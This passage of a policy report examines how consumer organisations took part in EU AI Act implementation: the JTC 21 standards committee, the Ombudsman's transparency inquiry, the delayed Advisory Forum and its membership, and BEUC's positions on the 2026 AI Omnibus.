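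A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory might count some of those independents as consultants, and companies' experts may have been less likely to answer. The claim is difficult to check because the results are on a platform that only participants can use. The Commission's figure also combines four groups, so it does not show how many experts represent consumers.

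The number of experts a group has in these committees matters because the working groups decide by consensus. Camille Dornier, who had recently left BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had seen an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. ANEC's task force copies this approach on a much smaller scale.

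Industry does not always get the standards it wants. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed for an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to serve as the European standard on quality management. That standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation using AI, so a lender could weigh harm to rejected applicants against its own profits. Other experts in JTC 21 objected, and the Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. ANEC may have contributed to the outcome, but the published accounts attribute it to the committee's experts in general and the Commission.

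### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The public cannot see who argued for what, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the minutes or the list of participants. Their code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or employer. If ANEC noticed that several "national" experts worked for the same company, it would have trouble saying so in public. Even the Commission sees only which national body appointed each expert, so a Microsoft employee appointed by the Irish body would be listed only under that body.

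In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, under which affiliations and minutes would be public and consultants would disclose their clients. Anjinho's opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for how the standards bodies worked. The EU's Court of Justice had held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies in detail.

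The Commission replied that it did monitor the process, with seven of its officials registered as observers. It rejected the expert-group rules because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a reasonable objection to the ban, but publishing the experts' employers would not exclude anyone. On publishing them, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It also argued that draft standards and minutes are not part of EU law, so the public's right to read finished harmonised standards does not extend to them.

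The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she nevertheless called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

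## The Advisory Forum, from the delayed selection to its first decisions

ANEC could send experts to the committee that writes AI standards, but consumer organisations were waiting for the Advisory Forum on guidelines and most other questions. The Commission took a long time to set it up.

The call for members invited experts from organisations with a proven record in AI-related fields and closed on 14 September 2025. ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025) passed it on to the construction sector. The Commission received more than 700 applications and appointed 174 members on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after the call closed. By then Parliament and the Council had reached a deal on the AI Omnibus. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the dates of its passage.

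| Date | Advisory Forum | AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Applications close | |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commission publishes its proposal |
| 29 April 2026 | Joint letter about the delay | |
| 7 May 2026 | | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement |
| 1 June 2026 | Commission appoints 174 members | |
| 16 June 2026 | | Parliament approves the text |
| 19 June 2026 | First meeting | |
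| 29 June 2026 | | Council adopts the text |
| 27 July 2026 | | Omnibus enters into force |
| 16 November 2026 | Second meeting | |

The first meeting took place online, according to FRA (2026), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. Parliament had voted on the Omnibus three days earlier.

### The letter of April 2026

Thirty organisations and five individuals, most of them academics, wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, on 29 April. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had brought the group together (ECNL, 2026). The signatories included BEUC, Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and the European Disability Forum, but not ANEC or vzbv.

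The signatories said they had asked the Office several times about the timeline and had not received enough information. They wanted it to prioritise the Forum, explain the selection and the next steps, and help civil society take part in applying the Act outside the Forum too. They did not ask for a particular number of seats for civil society or consumers.

Their main argument was about who gets heard without a Forum. Discussions on the bans, high-risk classification and fundamental rights were taking place "primarily between the AI Office and the AI Board". To influence them, an organisation needs to know which official is handling a question and usually needs someone in Brussels. They added that many groups have uncertain funding and can't keep staff free for a body with no starting date.

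This argument is weaker for BEUC than for some other signatories. BEUC has a Brussels office and national members with contacts in their own governments. The European Council of Autistic People, which also signed, probably has far fewer such contacts.

ECNL went further in a statement published with the letter, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). It complained that discussion of the Omnibus had been limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives. The letter BEUC signed does not include this complaint, and it acknowledges that public interest groups had taken part in ad hoc consultations. BEUC's own paper on the Omnibus that February responded to a consultation.

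The European Commission did not explain the delay when it announced the members. Its press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), said the selection also aimed for gender and geographical balance and for expertise in the sectors the Act covers. Sorting 700 applications by all these criteria takes time. The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel in the same announcement, so it may have wanted to launch both bodies together. Neither reason would explain why it told the applicants so little.

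An earlier Forum probably would not have changed the Omnibus much. The Commission published its proposal nine weeks after applications closed, so even a quick selection would probably have come too late for the drafting. The Forum also does not advise Parliament. The delay probably harmed consumer groups' influence more on guidelines, which the Commission writes itself. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) lists the guidelines on prohibited practices and high-risk systems among the work that went ahead without structured outside input.

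### BEUC's two papers on the Omnibus

BEUC set out its own position on the Omnibus in February and April 2026. Neither paper mentions the Forum.

The longer one, BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), began with objections to the procedure. The Commission had promised a "targeted modification" of the Act, but BEUC thought the proposal went significantly beyond that. BEUC also objected that the Commission had not supported the proposal with clear evidence or an impact assessment, which the Commission's own Better Regulation principles require.

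BEUC also argued that the main winners would be the non-European companies that already dominate the data industry. It cited an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory of how large technology companies had shaped the wider digital package. For the AI Act, the evidence is more mixed. Postponing the high-risk rules helps both large and small providers. Another change BEUC opposed would have extended small-company privileges to "small mid-caps", firms with 250 to 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, which are far smaller than the dominant companies. The Omnibus also made the AI Office directly responsible for overseeing the largest companies' own chatbots.

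BEUC said the Commission based the postponement "exclusively on industry calls", and that the companies asking for more time were mainly responsible for the late standards. The long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 in the standards committee gives the second claim some support. But "exclusively" is too strong, because the late choice of national authorities was another reason.

BEUC welcomed the AI Office's wider powers, provided they came with safeguards, transparency and enough resources. It expected the powers to improve monitoring and make enforcement more efficient. But the Office was still being built up and already had trouble with its existing tasks, and BEUC warned that "one bottleneck should not replace another". It also wanted national authorities to keep a strong role, since consumers often turn to them first.

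The April paper, BEUC's *AI Omnibus*, is a two-page list of recommendations for the trilogue. On most points, BEUC recommends either Parliament's position or the Council's.

### What the adopted text did about enforcement

BEUC got a clause on resources in the new Article 64(3). According to the text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to enforce the Act, and the preamble mentions a sufficient number of permanent staff with technical expertise. The clause names no amount and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". If the EU's budget does not provide the money, BEUC can probably do little beyond quoting the article.

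BEUC also wanted the Act itself to define the Office's powers. The proposal would have left much of this to implementing acts, which the Commission adopts without a vote in Parliament. The final law provides for inspections, fines, periodic penalties and binding commitments from companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). An implementing act will still set some of the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a draft of it. Consumer groups have reason to follow that draft, because procedural rules can determine who sees a case file or comments on a company's offer to change its product.

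BEUC did less well on the role of national authorities. It had asked for these authorities to be able to open proceedings against very large platforms and search engines if the Commission did not act, and wanted the same for the other AI systems the Commission supervises. The adopted Article 75 makes the Office "exclusively competent" for both groups, so a national authority can only ask it to act.

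The division of work is also complicated. Suppose a telephone company buys a customer-service chatbot from the developer of the underlying model. The AI Office supervises the developer, but a national authority supervises the telephone company because it is a deployer outside the developer's group. If the chatbot gives customers false information about their right to cancel, a consumer organisation may have to find out who was at fault before it knows where to complain.

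In February BEUC warned that market surveillance authorities could become "gatekeepers" if fundamental-rights bodies had to go through them to get companies' documents. The final Article 77 keeps the authorities as intermediaries.

BEUC did better on registration. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that they consider harmless. BEUC objected that outsiders would then not know how often companies used this exemption, or in which sectors. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but reduced the information that companies must enter. This makes it harder for the public to check whether an exemption was justified, which BEUC had wanted the entries to allow.

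It is hard to judge BEUC's influence from these results. By the time BEUC published its April paper, Parliament had already proposed the clause on resources, and both institutions wanted to keep the registration. BEUC's February paper may have helped, but other organisations were making similar points.

### Counting the seats

ECNL counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, or 21% of the 174, and concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups focused on rights and the public interest.

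The count does not show that the Commission broke Article 67, which requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Universities are normally non-commercial, and some members work at them. Nicola Gatti, for example, is a professor at a public university (Politecnico di Milano, *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026). If 51 of the other 138 members came from universities or similar institutions, the non-commercial side would have half the seats. That is plausible for a body whose members come from industry, academia and civil society.

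Some members are hard to place in either group. One is TECNALIA, a Spanish applied research centre, since such centres often do contract research for companies. It has one person on the Forum and another on the Scientific Panel (TECNALIA, 2026). It announced that both people "represent" it, although Panel members are supposed to serve in a personal capacity.

ECNL's figure could even overstate the presence of public interest groups, because many trade associations are legally non-profits. Academics do not represent consumers simply because they have no commercial interest. A professor of machine learning may understand how a credit-scoring model works without knowing anything about the complaints that reach a consumer advice centre. ECNL's concern about the small share of public interest groups is therefore reasonable, even if the Forum meets the legal test.

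The share is higher than the 12% civil society had in the Commission's 2018 expert group. But BEUC and ANEC held two of that group's 50 places, and the same proportion of the Forum would give consumer organisations about seven seats.

The European Commission lists the members in its Register of Commission Expert Groups. Its announcement of 1 June named none of the 174, and ECNL's count does not separate consumer organisations from other non-profits, so neither shows whether BEUC, ANEC or a national consumer organisation has a seat. Several other civil society groups, including ECNL, the think tank Open Future (2026) and the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2026), announced their own appointments. ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, said of the Omnibus that this was "the worst time to loosen the reins". She had been a member of the 2018 expert group.

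### The meeting of 16 November

The Forum began its work without co-chairs or rules of procedure. It agreed on both at its second meeting, in Brussels, as the European Commission reported in *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

The members chose Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office as co-chair for the non-commercial side, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-based predictive analytics, as co-chair for the commercial side. Neither represents a consumer organisation or one of the large model developers. Lázaro Cabrera's organisation had signed the April letter and criticised the third draft of the code of practice.

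The Commission's report says only that the rules of procedure give the Forum a clear framework for its work and decisions. It does not describe how members vote or who decides the make-up of sub-groups. ECNL had called these open questions in July and had sent the Commission recommendations on behalf of human-rights groups and researchers.

If each appointed member had one vote and decisions required a simple majority, the 36 non-profits would need at least 52 other votes to pass anything. Under a consensus rule, the non-profits could block an opinion they disliked, but so could the companies. A small group of consumer organisations might gain most from a right to attach a dissenting view, because the Commission would then at least read their argument in their own words.

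Sub-groups matter because the Forum has 174 members. If each spoke for two minutes, the meeting would take almost six hours. In November, after the AI Office had presented possible subjects for the Forum's advice, the members split into groups, each discussing either AI companions or AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The groups reported their conclusions to the plenary, but the Commission's account does not include them.

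AI companions are a good subject for consumer organisations because BEUC already has test results to offer. AI agents raise newer questions, such as whether the user, the airline or the agent's developer should pay when an agent books a non-refundable flight the user did not want. The AI Act alone will not settle this, and an organisation that handles such disputes would notice the gap sooner than most AI specialists.

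The Forum has also made contact with the AI Board, whose chair, Jean Carberry, spoke at the November meeting. Two days later Lázaro Cabrera addressed the Board, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). She introduced the Forum and described how the two bodies could work together, but did not yet offer advice. At that Board meeting, members also endorsed new rules under which they will elect a chair for two years, which should give the Forum's co-chairs a more stable contact.

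### What a consumer member can do now

A consumer organisation with a seat could start with AI companions by offering to work on any opinion the AI Office requests and asking the Forum to invite the people who tested the products for BEUC. An organisation without a seat could ask the AI Office for observer status. The Office may admit further observers and has already admitted one.

Standards may provide the next opportunity, since the Commission has to consult the Forum before requesting them. The Omnibus now obliges the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and EU product laws, including the one on toys. A consumer member could ask for the request to cover, for instance, how a manufacturer should test a talking doll with children of different ages. ANEC could then raise the same point when the committee drafts the standard.

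On other questions, a seat on the Forum may give a consumer organisation little extra say. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting the public until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. The AI Office wrote the draft with help from the Fundamental Rights Agency. Any consumer organisation can comment, whether or not it belongs to the Forum.

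A member could also press for the Forum's annual report to list each opinion next to what the Commission did about it.
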